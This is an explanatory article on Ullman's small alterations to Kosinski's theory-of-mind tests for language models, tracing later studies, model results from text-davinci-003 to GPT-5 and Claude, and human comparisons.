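# Ullman's altered theory-of-mind tests for language models, and the debate over what they show

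## What did Ullman change in the tests, and how did the model answer?

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to others and to predict their behaviour from them. David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term in a 1978 article that asked whether chimpanzees have this ability, and developmental psychologists soon asked the same about children. In February 2023 two psychologists disagreed about whether large language models have it. These models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word. Michal Kosinski of Stanford University reported that the newest of them passed standard theory-of-mind tests about as well as nine-year-old children. On 16 February Tomer Ullman of Harvard University posted a reply showing that, after he made small changes to two of Kosinski's test stories, the same model gave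 wrong answers about what the characters believed.

### The two tests and Kosinski's claim

Both men worked with false-belief tasks. The tester tells or acts out a short story in which a character believes something untrue, then asks what the character thinks or will do. The person taking the test knows the truth. Wellman, Cross and Watson explained in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (2001) that a false belief is a good test case because it shows whether a child separates what is in someone's mind from what is in the world. If the character's belief were true, the child could answer correctly just by reporting the facts.

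The older of the two tasks is the unexpected-transfer task, also known as the Sally-Anne test. In the version that Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published in 1983, a boy called Maxi puts chocolate in a cupboard and goes out to play, and his mother moves it to a drawer. Children are then asked where Maxi will look when he comes back. Four- and five-year-olds often answer correctly that he will look in the cupboard, while three-year-olds typically say the drawer, where the chocolate really is. In the unexpected-contents task, a child opens a misleading container, such as a crayon box with candies in it, and then has to say what someone who hasn't looked inside will expect to find.

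These famous stories may well have been in a language model's training text, so Kosinski (2023), in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, used new ones. Research assistants who did not know his hypothesis wrote 20 stories of each type. In his main unexpected-contents example, a bag contains popcorn but is labeled "chocolate". Sam finds the bag, which she has never seen before. She cannot see inside it but reads the label, so she should believe that it holds chocolate. In the unexpected-transfer example, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves for school. Mark moves the cat to a box and also leaves. John comes back not knowing what happened while he was away, so he should believe that the cat is still in the basket.

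The model that did best was text-davinci-003, which OpenAI released in November 2022 and which Kosinski and Ullman both called GPT-3.5 at the time. Kosinski gave it a prompt, consisting of a story and the beginning of a sentence, and let it continue. He recorded the next word and the completion probabilities of "popcorn" and "chocolate", meaning how likely the model was to continue with each. He reset the model after every prompt so that no answer could influence the next.

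Each story had three prompts. One checked the facts. In it, Sam opens the bag and sees what it is full of, and the model gave "popcorn" a probability of 100%. Another tested the belief directly. After "She believes that the bag is full of", the model gave "chocolate" 99% and "popcorn" 0%. Kosinski worried that merely mentioning a belief might hint that it was wrong, so he added an indirect prompt in which Sam is delighted to have found the bag and "loves eating" something. The model gave "chocolate" 82% and "popcorn" 14%. For John, the direct prompt was about where he thinks the cat is, and the indirect one was about where he will look for it. The model gave "basket" 98% on both.

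Kosinski also ran a reversed version of every story, such as one with chocolate in the bag and "popcorn" on the label, and counted a task as solved only if the model got all six answers right. By that rule, text-davinci-003 solved 17 of the 20 unexpected-contents tasks and all 20 unexpected-transfer tasks. The total is 37 out of 40, or 92.5%, which is presumably why the preprint of 10 February 2023 has 93% in its abstract and 92% in its discussion. That preprint was the current version when Ullman replied, and it contains the comparison with nine-year-olds that he cited.

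The age comparisons are the weakest part of the claim, and both the scores and the ages depend on the version of the preprint. In the February version, Kosinski equated a score of 70% with the performance of seven-year-olds, using child data in which five-year-olds solved 43% of the tasks. The August revision, Kosinski (2023), *Theory of Mind Might Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, raised the score needed to match a seven-year-old to 90%. Kosinski had by then added true-belief controls, which are near-copies of each story in which the character should believe the truth, and text-davinci-003's score had dropped to 35%, level with three-year-olds.

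Kosinski considered two explanations for the February result. The model might be exploiting some unknown regularity in language that gives the right answers without any grasp of mental states. But then people might be exploiting it too, he argued, and psychologists would have to re-examine decades of research that relied on these tests. He also hypothesized that an ability like theory of mind had emerged as a by-product of the models' growing skill with language.

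Kosinski had also run two checks that bear on Ullman's changes. He shuffled the words of each example story 10,000 times to see whether word counts alone would produce the right answers, and they did not. The model gave a correct combination for only 3% of the scrambled Sam stories and 11% of the scrambled John stories, where picking between the two words at random would give 12.5%. He also fed the stories in one sentence at a time. On the indirect prompt, "popcorn" and "chocolate" each had a probability of about 50% until the sentence in which Sam cannot see into the bag, when "chocolate" jumped to about 80%. When Kosinski had Mark move the cat while John watched, the probability that John would look in the old place fell to 10%. So in these two stories, at least, the model's answers shifted with what the characters could see.

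### The eight variations

In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) used Kosinski's procedure and model, and reworded his belief prompts only slightly. He wrote four variations each of Sam's story and John's story. Every variation relies on something young children already understand, for instance that people can see into open containers, or that they learn things from friends they trust. After the change, the character should believe the truth, or at least no longer have a reason to believe the falsehood.

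In 1A, the simplest change to Sam's story, Ullman made the bag of transparent plastic, added that its contents are visible, and cut the line about Sam not being able to see inside. In 1B the bag is opaque again, but Sam cannot read, so she looks at the label without reading it. In 1C a friend tells Sam, before she enters the room, that the bag has popcorn in it and that she should ignore the label. Ullman states that Sam believes her friend. Sam then finds the bag and reads the label.

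Variation 1D came out of other attempts, which Ullman mentions but does not list. He had noticed that the model's answer shifted strongly towards the label when the character read it at the end of the story. So he wrote an extreme case in which Sam herself fills the bag with popcorn and writes the label, and then, at the end of the story, looks at the bag and reads that it has chocolate in it.

In version 2A of John's story, Ullman replaced the basket with a glass chest and the box with a transparent plastic one, so John can see the cat when he walks in. In 2B the containers are ordinary, but the cat sits *on* the basket, Mark moves it *onto* the box, and John looks around the room when he returns. In 2C Mark phones John to say he is going to move the cat to the box, and John believes him.

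Some of these changes lengthen the story or add an interaction, so a defender of the model could blame its errors on the extra complexity. Variation 2D adds almost nothing to the story. John and Mark both come back, and the prompts ask about Mark, who put the cat in the box. Ullman reasoned that Mark's beliefs are as easy to infer as John's. A model that had only learned from many Sally-Anne stories to name the place where the object no longer is would give the same wrong answer for both men.

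The table compares Ullman's results with Kosinski's figures for the two original stories. The direct prompt is about what the character believes or thinks. The indirect prompt is about what Sam loves eating, or where John or Mark will look.

| Story | Change | What the character should believe | Direct prompt | Indirect prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam, original | none | chocolate | chocolate 99%, popcorn 0% | chocolate 82%, popcorn 14% |
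| 1A | the bag is transparent | popcorn | chocolate 95%, popcorn 0% | popcorn 58%, chocolate 36% |
| 1B | Sam cannot read | no reason to expect chocolate | chocolate 98%, popcorn 0% | chocolate 78%, popcorn 15% |
| 1C | a trusted friend tells Sam the truth | popcorn | chocolate 97%, popcorn 2% | chocolate 81%, popcorn 13% |
| 1D | Sam filled and labelled the bag | popcorn | chocolate 87%, popcorn 10% | chocolate 63%, popcorn 35% |
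| John, original | none | in the basket | basket 98%, box 0% | basket 98%, box 0% |
| 2A | both containers are transparent | in the box | chest 94%, box 0% | chest 90%, box 2% |
| 2B | the cat is on the containers, not in them | on the box | basket 97%, box 0% | basket 74%, box 25% |
| 2C | Mark tells John about the move | in the box | basket 97%, box 0% | basket 94%, box 3% |
| 2D | the question is about Mark | in the box | basket 99%, box 1% | basket 54%, box 43% |

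Ullman reported further failures without giving figures. The model still made the errors in 2A when he added that John looks carefully around the room, and when he went back to opaque containers but had the cat's tail stick out of the box. It made similar mistakes in a variation related to 2C, in which John phones Mark and asks him to move the cat, and Mark agrees.

### How bad were the failures?

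On the direct prompt, text-davinci-003 was wrong all eight times, and it gave the wrong word a probability of at least 87% each time. Its errors were the opposite of a young child's. A three-year-old who fails the Maxi story ignores the false belief and names the place where the chocolate really is, whereas the model attributed false beliefs to people who could see the truth or had set up the situation themselves. A program that ignored the characters and only reported where things were would have failed Kosinski's original tests but got at least seven of Ullman's eight right. The model's errors therefore fit Ullman's suspicion of a learned habit better than they fit a general inability to follow the story.

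The model's answers to the indirect prompt were less uniform. It still favoured the wrong word in seven of the eight variations, though in 2D by only 54% to 43%. In 1B and 1C, the probabilities were within a few points of those for the unaltered Sam story. The probabilities for 2C were similarly close to those for its own original story, and 2A's were nearly as close. The changes had more effect in 1D, 2B and 2D, but not enough to reverse the answer. "Popcorn" rose from 14% to 35% in 1D, and "box" rose from nothing to 25% in 2B and 43% in 2D.

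Kosinski's worry about the direct prompt may explain part of the gap. If the word "believes" hints at a mistake, the hint helped the model in Kosinski's stories, where the character is mistaken, and hurt it in Ullman's, where the character should not be. In all eight variations, the model gave the wrong word a lower probability on the indirect prompt than on the direct one. Some of that drop comes from the prompt itself, since the probability of "chocolate" also fell from 99% to 82% in the original Sam story. John's original story showed no such drop, so the fall from 99% to 54% in 2D is harder to explain by wording alone.

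Variation 1A is the only case where the model's answers to the two prompts conflict. In one completion, Sam believes that the transparent bag is full of chocolate; in the other, she is delighted to have found it because she loves eating popcorn. Under Kosinski's all-or-nothing scoring this counts as a failure, because one answer is wrong. The result is still weaker than Ullman first thought, since an earlier version of his paper reported that the model chose "chocolate" on both prompts. He later corrected this. As far as he could tell, the mistake came from typing two spaces instead of one before the sentence in which Sam finds the bag. With the extra space, "chocolate" was the top answer at 53%; without it, "chocolate" got 36%.

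The correction removes one of Ullman's sixteen wrong answers and also casts doubt on the close results. If a stray space can move a probability by 17 points and change which answer is more likely, neither the 58% to 36% success nor the 54% to 43% failure is firm. The direct-prompt results are much further from an even split, and a shift of that size would not reverse any of them.

### Limits of the design

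Ullman altered two of Kosinski's 40 stories, one of each type, and tested one model. He chose text-davinci-003 because it had scored highest, and he expected weaker models to fail wherever it failed. That expectation is reasonable for the models that existed in February 2023, but it does not extend to later ones, which Ullman himself thought would likely pass. He also picked the changes by hand and says he does not list every case he tried, so readers can't calculate from his paper how often a small change makes the model answer wrongly. His argument does not need that rate, because he holds that a revealing failure should outweigh a high average. Readers who want one have to look to larger studies.

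Ullman also reported each story in only one direction. In the Sam stories, the bag held popcorn and was labeled "chocolate". Kosinski had routinely swapped the words. Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024) also swapped contents and labels when they revisited the transparent container in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, in case a model simply associates some objects with some containers. A general preference for "chocolate" is unlikely to explain Ullman's results, because the model also got the cat stories wrong, but his four Sam variations don't rule out that it added to the numbers.

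The most serious gap is that Ullman did not test the altered stories on people. Jones, Trott and Bergen made this point in *Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory* (2024). They noted that Kosinski had no human baseline for his new stories either, since he compared the model with published results from children who had taken other versions of the tasks. A human control group would still be useful even though the right answer to most of the variations looks obvious, because the wording is less clear than it seems. All four cat stories still end with the statement that the returning characters do not know what happened while they were away. In 2C, this is hard to reconcile with the phone call, in which John has just heard what Mark was about to do. In 2D, it also applies to Mark, who moved the cat himself, so a reader might wonder whether something else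 happened after he left.

Variation 1B has a different problem. Sam cannot read, so she has no evidence about what is in the bag, yet both prompts presuppose that she has some idea. Neither "chocolate" nor "popcorn" is a good answer, and it is not clear what a careful human reader would write in the blank. Pi and colleagues recommended testing such variants on people and recording reaction time and effort as well as accuracy, to reveal any hidden difficulty in the story before anyone blamed the model for it. Human data on such altered stories came only later.

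## Did the failures hold up in larger tests and later models?

Ullman's eight stories showed that text-davinci-003 could fail, but not how often. Kosinski himself provided some of the missing figures when he revised his study. He revised it twice on the advice of journal reviewers, and wrote that critics such as Ullman had helped him improve its methods. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2023), the revised study, uses data from June to November 2023 and appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2024.

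### Kosinski's controls

Each of the 40 tasks now has eight stories: a false-belief story, three true-belief controls and reversed versions of all four. Two prompts follow each story, one about the facts and one about the character's belief. A model has to answer all 16 prompts correctly to solve a task, up from six in February 2023.

Sam's controls are an open container, a correct label and an informed protagonist. In the open-container control, she looks inside the bag before she reads the label. In the informed-protagonist control, a cousin phones to say that there is popcorn inside, whatever the label says, and she believes it. John's controls are similar. He watches Mark move the cat, Mark phones to tell him about the move, or Mark only plays with the cat and puts it back in the basket.

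Kosinski also reworded the original stories. In the new belief prompt, Sam calls a friend to say she has just found a bag full of something, so the word "believes" no longer hints at a mistake. Kosinski also removed the sentence in John's stories saying that he doesn't know what happened while he was away. That sentence seemed to conflict with the phone call in Ullman's 2C, and without it the informed-protagonist story tests more clearly whether a model uses what John has heard.

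By the revised paper's count, text-davinci-003 had solved 90% of the original tasks. It solved 60% (24 of 40) after the rewording, and only 20% (8 of 40) when it also had to get the controls right. So on two thirds of the tasks where it handled the false-belief stories, it got at least one control wrong. This confirms Ullman's finding for the model he tested, on stories he did not help choose.

The score of GPT-4, in its June 2023 version, fell much less, from 95% to 75%. It solved 18 of the 20 unexpected-contents tasks and 12 of the 20 unexpected-transfer tasks. According to Kosinski, the models' training data was collected before September 2021, so GPT-4 is unlikely to have learned the answers from Ullman's paper.

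The all-or-nothing rule makes these scores lower than the share of prompts the models answered correctly. A model that always got the facts right and got each of the eight belief prompts right 82% of the time, independently of the others, would solve only about 20% of the tasks (0.82^8 ≈ 0.2). By the same calculation, a score of 75% corresponds to about 96% accuracy on each belief prompt. Real errors probably cluster, so these figures are only illustrations, but a score of 20% does not mean that text-davinci-003 got 80% of the controls wrong.

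### What the controls leave untested

Kosinski's controls are easier than Ullman's variations in one important respect, because Kosinski states the decisive fact outright when he writes that Sam "looks inside" the open container. Ullman doesn't state this in 1A, so the reader has to infer that a person reading the label on a clear plastic bag will also see the popcorn. Variations 2A and 2B require the same step when John walks into a room where the cat is in plain view. In Kosinski's nearest equivalent, John is present during the move, which is a different way of finding out.

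The order of events differs too. In Kosinski's story, Sam reads the label first and her cousin calls last. In Ullman's 1C, the friend speaks first and the label comes last. Ullman had noticed that the model's answer tended to follow the label when it was read at the end. GPT-4 completed the informed-protagonist story with "popcorn" 99.6% of the time, but that could reflect the order of the sentences as well as any grasp of what Sam has learned. In the open-container story, where the label comes last, "popcorn" fell to 88.5% and "chocolate" rose to 11.5%. One story is weak evidence, but the difference is in the direction Ullman's observation would predict.

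Kosinski's controls did not cover three of Ullman's other changes: a character who cannot read, a character who wrote the misleading label herself, and a question about the beliefs of the person who moved the object. GPT-4's 75% score is therefore good evidence that it could usually follow the beliefs of characters who look or are explicitly corrected, but it does not show whether GPT-4 would have passed most of Ullman's eight variations.

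### Ullman's changes as a dataset

Shapira, Levy and colleagues had already tested that in May 2023, in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to hints from its owner. They applied Ullman's changes to Kosinski's stories, with up to four alterations per story, and ended up with 110 unexpected-contents and 73 unexpected-transfer examples.

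GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 did not provide word probabilities as text-davinci-003 had, so Shapira and colleagues used multiple-choice questions. They put one unrelated example before each story to show the model the format, minimized the randomness of the output, and averaged the accuracy on two questions about the character's belief.

On unexpected-contents stories with a transparent container, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 both scored 18.8%. Guessing between the contents and the label would give 50%, so both models systematically picked the label. Pi and colleagues later repeated this part with 14 scenarios, asking each model 20 times per scenario, and got 22% for GPT-3.5-turbo and 20% for GPT-4. The failure was clearer in these two models than in the older text-davinci-003, whose answers to Ullman's 1A had been split.

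Both models also did substantially worse than their predecessors when the character could not read the label or had written it herself. Correct labels gave them little trouble. The results for the unexpected-transfer stories were more mixed. GPT-4 scored as follows:

| Story | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unaltered false-belief story | 97.5% |
| Someone tells the character about the move (2C) | 83.3% |
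| The question is about the other person (2D) | 68.8% |
| Transparent containers (2A) | 0% |
| The object is on the containers, not in them (2B) | 0% |

An older model, text-davinci-002, did better on three of these. It scored 93.8% on the question about the other person, 66.7% on transparent containers and 71.4% on the change from "in" to "on". Ullman had expected weaker models to fail wherever text-davinci-003 failed, and these results seem to contradict that. But text-davinci-002 solved only 5% of the false-belief tasks in Kosinski's revised study. A model that simply names the object's real location will get all three variations right, which probably explains the high scores better than any understanding of what the characters could see.

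If so, the newer models had become good at false-belief stories but gave the same answers to stories that only resembled them. That is close to Ullman's suspicion of a learned habit, but GPT-4 did not always name the old location. It got most of the stories right in which someone tells the character about the move, where the old location is the wrong answer. Some of the categories were probably small (71.4% is five out of seven), so the middling scores are imprecise. The two zeros are harder to attribute to chance, especially as Shapira and colleagues got similar results when they generated the answers again.

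In the same paper, Shapira and colleagues also compared models' scores on Kosinski's unexpected-transfer stories and on ToMi, an older dataset of similar stories in which some information is missing or repeated. This comparison does not depend on Ullman's choice of changes. They matched the question format and left out questions about what one character thinks another character thinks. GPT-4 and text-davinci-003 both scored 87% on Kosinski's stories, but on ToMi GPT-4 scored 52% and text-davinci-003 scored 21%.

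### New stories for reasoning models

Most of these tests asked for an immediate answer, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledged that GPT-4 might do better on its weak points if it reasoned step by step. Developers have since trained models to write out a long chain of reasoning by default before they answer. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, January 2026) reports how such models handle Ullman's changes.

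They tested OpenAI's GPT-5, DeepSeek's R1, xAI's Grok 3 mini and an unspecified version of Anthropic's Claude. They tested Claude with its reasoning switched on and then off. Because Ullman's stories had been online for nearly three years and might have been in the newer models' training data, they wrote a new story for each variation, replacing the popcorn in a bag with toys in a shoe box and the cat with a flower.

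An answer earned two points if the answer and the reasoning were both correct, and none if the reasoning was wrong. It earned one point if the reasoning was nearly correct, or if the model changed its answer when asked to explain it. De Haan and colleagues then halved the scores, making the maximum 1 per question. The table adds the scores for the two questions in each variation, so the maximum is 2 per variation and 14 overall.

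| Model | 1A | 1B | 1C | 1D | 2A | 2B | 2C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, reasoning on | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| GPT-5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 9.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| Grok 3 mini | 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| Claude, reasoning off | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 7 |

Most of the failures Ullman found do not appear in these results. Claude with reasoning got full marks on all four shoe-box and signpost stories and on 2C, and the other reasoning models came close. They also had almost no trouble with transparent access in the contents story, where GPT-4 had scored 18.8%. But every model scored zero on 2A and 2B, as GPT-4 had in 2023, except that GPT-5 got half marks on 2A. All the models passed the standard Sally-Anne test, which de Haan and colleagues also gave them.

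The sample is very small, with one story and two questions for each variation. The three-point gap between Claude with and without reasoning is made up of six half marks. De Haan and colleagues also wrote a new story for 2D, the variation with the fewest changes, but it is missing from their table of results.

A model can also earn half marks when its first answer is wrong. In the new 1D, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, writes the label himself and then reads "nike shoes" on it. With its reasoning off, Claude replied that Jake believes the box contains Nike shoes. When asked why, it reversed itself and pointed out that Jake had just put the toys there. Ullman would have counted the first answer as a failure, and it is the same error that text-davinci-003 made about Sam. GPT-5 also had to explain its answers in a follow-up, because it showed too little of its reasoning. The follow-up gave it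 a chance to correct itself. Claude with reasoning did not need or get that chance, so the two models' scores are not strictly comparable.

GPT-5's only zero outside 2A and 2B was on a question with no good answer. In the new 1B, Jake, who cannot read, wants to drive to Leiden and sees a road sign. The second question is which way he will turn, but the story gives no way of knowing. Ullman's 1B had the same flaw. The new version is also easier in one way, because the sign is accurate and no false label can mislead a model.

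### The two variations that every model failed

The wording of the new 2A and 2B makes those zeros weaker evidence against the models than they seem. In 2A, Adu puts a flower in a transparent plastic bag of water and leaves for school. Lin moves it to an aquarium and also leaves. Then Adu comes back and enters the room. The story never says that the aquarium is transparent, though most readers would assume it. In 2B, Lin moves the flower from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase. Ullman's version included the sentence "John looks around the room," but neither new story says that Adu looks at anything before he decides where the flower is.

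Both stories also keep the statement that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away. In summarising its reasoning on 2B, Claude called this "the key point" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest, where he had left the flower. It also described the story as "a classic false belief task", which suggests that it had recognised a familiar pattern and missed the change. De Haan and colleagues caution that such summaries do not always reflect how a model reached its answer.

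The statement about what Adu doesn't know cannot be the whole explanation, because the new 2C contains it too. In 2C, Lin phones Adu to say he is going to move the flower, and all four reasoning models got full marks. They set the statement aside when the story told them what Adu had learned, but not when they had to infer what he would see. De Haan and colleagues suspect that this inference requires picturing the scene.

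A fairer test would restore the sentence saying that John looks around the room. Ullman reported that text-davinci-003 still failed 2A when John looked carefully around the room, so the sentence would not have helped that model. It might well help a reasoning model, but the scores from January 2026 can't show whether it would.

Results from a larger test in the same paper suggest that the underlying tendency is real. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results that Hyunwoo Kim and others published in 2025 on a reworded version of ToMi, with separate scores for true and false beliefs. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, answered 100% of the false-belief questions correctly but only 36% of the true-belief ones. GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before answering, did better on true beliefs (80.5%) than on false ones (38.5%). More reasoning made the imbalance worse in o3-mini, whose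 true-belief score fell from 65.5% at low effort to 28.5% at high effort while its false-belief score rose from 62.5% to 99.5%. More effort helped o1, but its true-belief score reached only 49% even at high effort. Averaging the two scores would hide o1-preview's weakness on true beliefs, since its overall score of 68% was well above GPT-4o's 59.5%.

### Beyond the stories

GPT-5 scored zero on 2B, but it outperformed people on some tasks where a model must use its view of another mind. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (June 2026) tests whether models can bring about particular beliefs in others by planning and acting. On goals that involved creating a false belief, GPT-5's success rate was about 25 percentage points above that of people, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was about 21 points below it.

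In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models and people play repeated games against computer opponents. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, some opponents tried to anticipate the player's next move and others did not. GPT-5 adjusted to the different opponents and did better than the human players. In a second game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk and an employer decides whether to inspect. GPT-5's average payoff in this game did not differ significantly from that of the human players.

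Given these results, a general inability to track other minds is unlikely to explain GPT-5's zero on 2B. Neither study varied what a character can see on entering a room, so the results don't show that GPT-5 would notice this.

Newer models had also superseded all of the ones described here by December 2026, and scores from 2023 or 2025 don't show how often the newer models fail Ullman's variations. Sohail and colleagues collected their model data between August and October 2025, and GPT-5 was released in August 2025. *Understanding Large Language Models*, a review from July 2026, still draws on work with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 when it discusses Ullman's critique.

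## Do the failures show that theory of mind is missing?

A model that gives a wrong answer about what Sam believes may still be able to reason about her mind. In his revised study, Kosinski recalled a well-known case in which underprivileged children failed an item on an intelligence test because they did not know what a "regatta" is, though they may have had the ability the testers wanted to measure. He argued that text-davinci-003 might similarly have failed the stories about transparent containers because it did not understand transparency.

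Ullman had similarly allowed that the error in 2B, in which the cat sits on the containers, might reflect a failure of theory of mind, scene understanding or relational reasoning, or more than one of these. Relational reasoning includes grasping words such as "on" and "in", and he noted that image-generating models also had trouble with such relations.

These explanations cover only some of the eight variations. Transparency matters in 1A and 2A, and the change from "in" to "on" matters in 2B. But text-davinci-003 also got 1C and 2C wrong, where someone tells the character the truth, and 2D, where Mark moved the cat himself. A poor grasp of transparency can't explain those failures. The objection matters more for the reasoning models that de Haan and colleagues tested, because 2A and 2B were almost the only variations they still failed.

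### Is the word "transparent" the problem?

Pi and colleagues tested this by changing the wording, in small steps, of the transparent-container stories that Shapira and colleagues had built on Ullman's 1A. Each step spelled out something the model might have failed to infer. In one story, a transparent container in a freezer is full of ice cream but has "jam" on its label. Anna finds it, reads the label and is delighted. The model then completes "She loves eating" with either "ice cream" or "jam", so guessing would be right half the time. Every percentage in the table is based on 280 answers.

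| Wording | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The container is "transparent" | 22% | 20% |
| The container is "see-through" | 19% | 20% |
| It is transparent and "anyone can see inside" | 19% | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She looks carefully at the container, then reads the label | 33% | 36% |
| She reads the label, looks at the container and "recognizes what is inside" | 54% | 90% |
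| The same, but she "recognizes what it says" | not tested | 27% |
| The same, but she "visualizes what is inside" | not tested | 56% |

If the models had simply not known the word "transparent", explaining it should have helped, but it made no difference to either of them. GPT-4 chose the label four times out of five even when the story included the fact that anyone could see inside. This counts against the simplest version of Kosinski's objection, although Pi and colleagues caution that the models might still have a weak grasp of transparency.

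GPT-4's score doubled when Anna looked at the container, but it stayed below chance. The order in which she looked and read made little difference, so the models were not just relying on whichever came last. Scores rose much more when the text also said that Anna "recognizes what is inside". GPT-4 then solved 11 of the 14 scenarios by a standard similar to Kosinski's.

However, that last wording nearly states the answer. If Anna recognizes what is inside, she knows that it is ice cream, and the model only has to connect this with what she is delighted to have found. A score of 90% shows that GPT-4 could use a character's knowledge once the story supplied it, but not that it could work out that knowledge for itself.

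Pi and colleagues decided to add the last two wordings after seeing the first results, to check other explanations for the jump. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn the version of GPT-3.5-turbo they had used. When Anna recognizes what the label says, the story is just as long and the label is just as far from the question, but GPT-4 scored only 27%. "Visualizes" refers to her mind without implying that she knows the contents, since people can visualize things that aren't there. GPT-4 still scored 56% with that wording, so drawing attention to the contents or to Anna's thoughts may explain some of the improvement. The further rise to 90% is harder to explain that way.

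Pi and colleagues concluded from this that GPT-4 was failing to infer that someone who looks at a transparent container will recognize what is in it. Kosinski's open-container control suggests a narrower gap, because GPT-4 had to infer that Sam recognizes what she sees in the bag. GPT-4 solved 18 of the 20 unexpected-contents tasks, and solving each one required passing this control. It therefore seems to have linked seeing with knowing when a character looked *inside* a container, but much less often when she looked *at* a transparent one. The comparison is rough because the questions in the two studies differed. A simple way to check whether the gap is this narrow would be to add "looks inside" to Pi and colleagues' transparent-container stories.

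If this is right, Kosinski's objection still holds in a modified form. GPT-4 may have known what "transparent" means but not used that knowledge when working out what a particular person could see. Whether this is a gap in theory of mind or in physical common sense depends partly on definitions. Pi and colleagues say such inferences are arguably a crucial part of theory of mind. They also doubt that GPT-4 relied only on superficial patterns, because their reworded stories were no closer to Kosinski's originals than the stories it had failed.

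### How people answered

Ullman had assumed that his changes would not matter to anyone with theory of mind. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues tested this assumption in November 2023 with 757 native English speakers aged 18 to 70, whom they recruited online (*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, 2024). Each person read one story and answered one question about where a character would look for something.

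The supplement to *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* contains all three stories, which are about John's cat, Lucy's carton of orange juice and the chocolate biscuits that Grace's grandmother keeps for her. Each has a standard false-belief version and four altered versions, which correspond to Ullman's 2A to 2D. About 50 people answered each of the 15 items. The researchers also gave each item 15 times to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B, starting a new chat every time.

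| Version | What changes | People | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent (2A) | the containers are see-through | failed | failed |
| Preposition (2B) | the object is on things, not in them | failed | failed |
| Testimony (2C) | the mover tells the character about the move | passed | failed |
| Mover (2D) | the question is about the person who moved the object | passed | not listed as a failure |

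LLaMA2-70B did about as badly as the GPT models overall but consistently passed the mover version. People who failed were likely to say the character would look where he or she had left the object, and the models gave the same answer. The table follows Strachan and colleagues' written summary of their chart, which plots the average score for each version.

Some participants may have asked a chatbot. Strachan and colleagues excluded 13 people across the whole study who seemed to have used a language model or who had not answered the question. Undetected copying is unlikely to explain the pattern, though, since people passed the testimony stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed.

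Strachan and colleagues noticed that people passed the versions in which the character knows where the juice is before entering the kitchen. In the testimony stories, Lucy gets a text message about the juice before she comes home, and in the mover stories, Mia put it in the fridge herself. People failed the transparent and preposition versions, in which the character comes back with a false belief and can correct it only by noticing the object on arrival.

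Those two versions correspond to 2A and 2B, where the reasoning models in de Haan and colleagues' study scored close to zero. The same models got full or nearly full marks on 2C, so on these three variations their results resemble people's more closely than GPT-4's do. This weakens the case that the reasoning models lack theory of mind. Adults in an online study presumably have theory of mind, so a wrong answer on these stories can't by itself show that someone lacks it. The resemblance doesn't show that the models have it either, because people and models may give the same answer for different reasons.

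### What will John do when he comes back?

The human results also raise the question of whether Ullman's answer is right. In 2A, John comes home believing that the cat is in the glass chest where he left it, but if he looks around when he enters the room, he sees the cat in the plastic box and changes his mind. Strachan and colleagues asked, "When John comes back home, where will he look for the cat?" People will say the chest if they take this to be about John's first move, or the box if they imagine him looking around the room first.

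The phrase "look for" supports the first reading, since John has no need to look for a cat he can already see. So does the statement that he doesn't know what happened while he was away. As with the reasoning models, that statement can't be the only cause of the errors, because people passed the testimony and mover stories, which also contain it.

The preposition stories should have been clearer, because in them the character looks around the room, but people still failed them. The next sentence is that John doesn't know what happened in the room, which a reader could take to mean that he looked and learned nothing. In Grace's story, she might also go to the usual place out of habit, because she always gets her biscuits there. Adding a sentence about looking around to de Haan and colleagues' stories would therefore probably not be enough to make them a fair test. The question would also have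 to specify the moment, for instance by asking where John thinks the cat is once he has looked around.

Ullman's direct prompt comes closer to doing this. "John thinks that the cat is in the" follows the sentence in which John enters the room, so it more naturally refers to what he believes now. On that prompt, text-davinci-003 strongly favoured the old place in both 2A and 2B. Strachan and colleagues cast doubt on the answer to Ullman's indirect prompt, but they did not ask people what John thinks, so it remains unknown how people would complete the direct one.

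The transparent bag in 1A is a clearer case. Sam is close enough to read the label, so it is hard to see how she could miss the popcorn. Strachan and colleagues tested only unexpected-transfer stories, although Pi and colleagues cite the human failures in that study as if they also applied to contents stories like this one. Those failures therefore give no reason to excuse GPT-4's score of 20% on the contents stories.

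### Auxiliary task demands

Ullman later accepted part of the objection. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) acknowledge that altered stories can add auxiliary task demands, which are things a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. If a model or a person failed Ullman's 1A because they didn't know what "transparency" meant, or couldn't apply the idea to the scene, they write, researchers should hesitate before blaming a lack of theory of mind. Hu, Sosa and Ullman expect the problem to grow, because better models will need harder tests, and harder tests usually add more of these demands.

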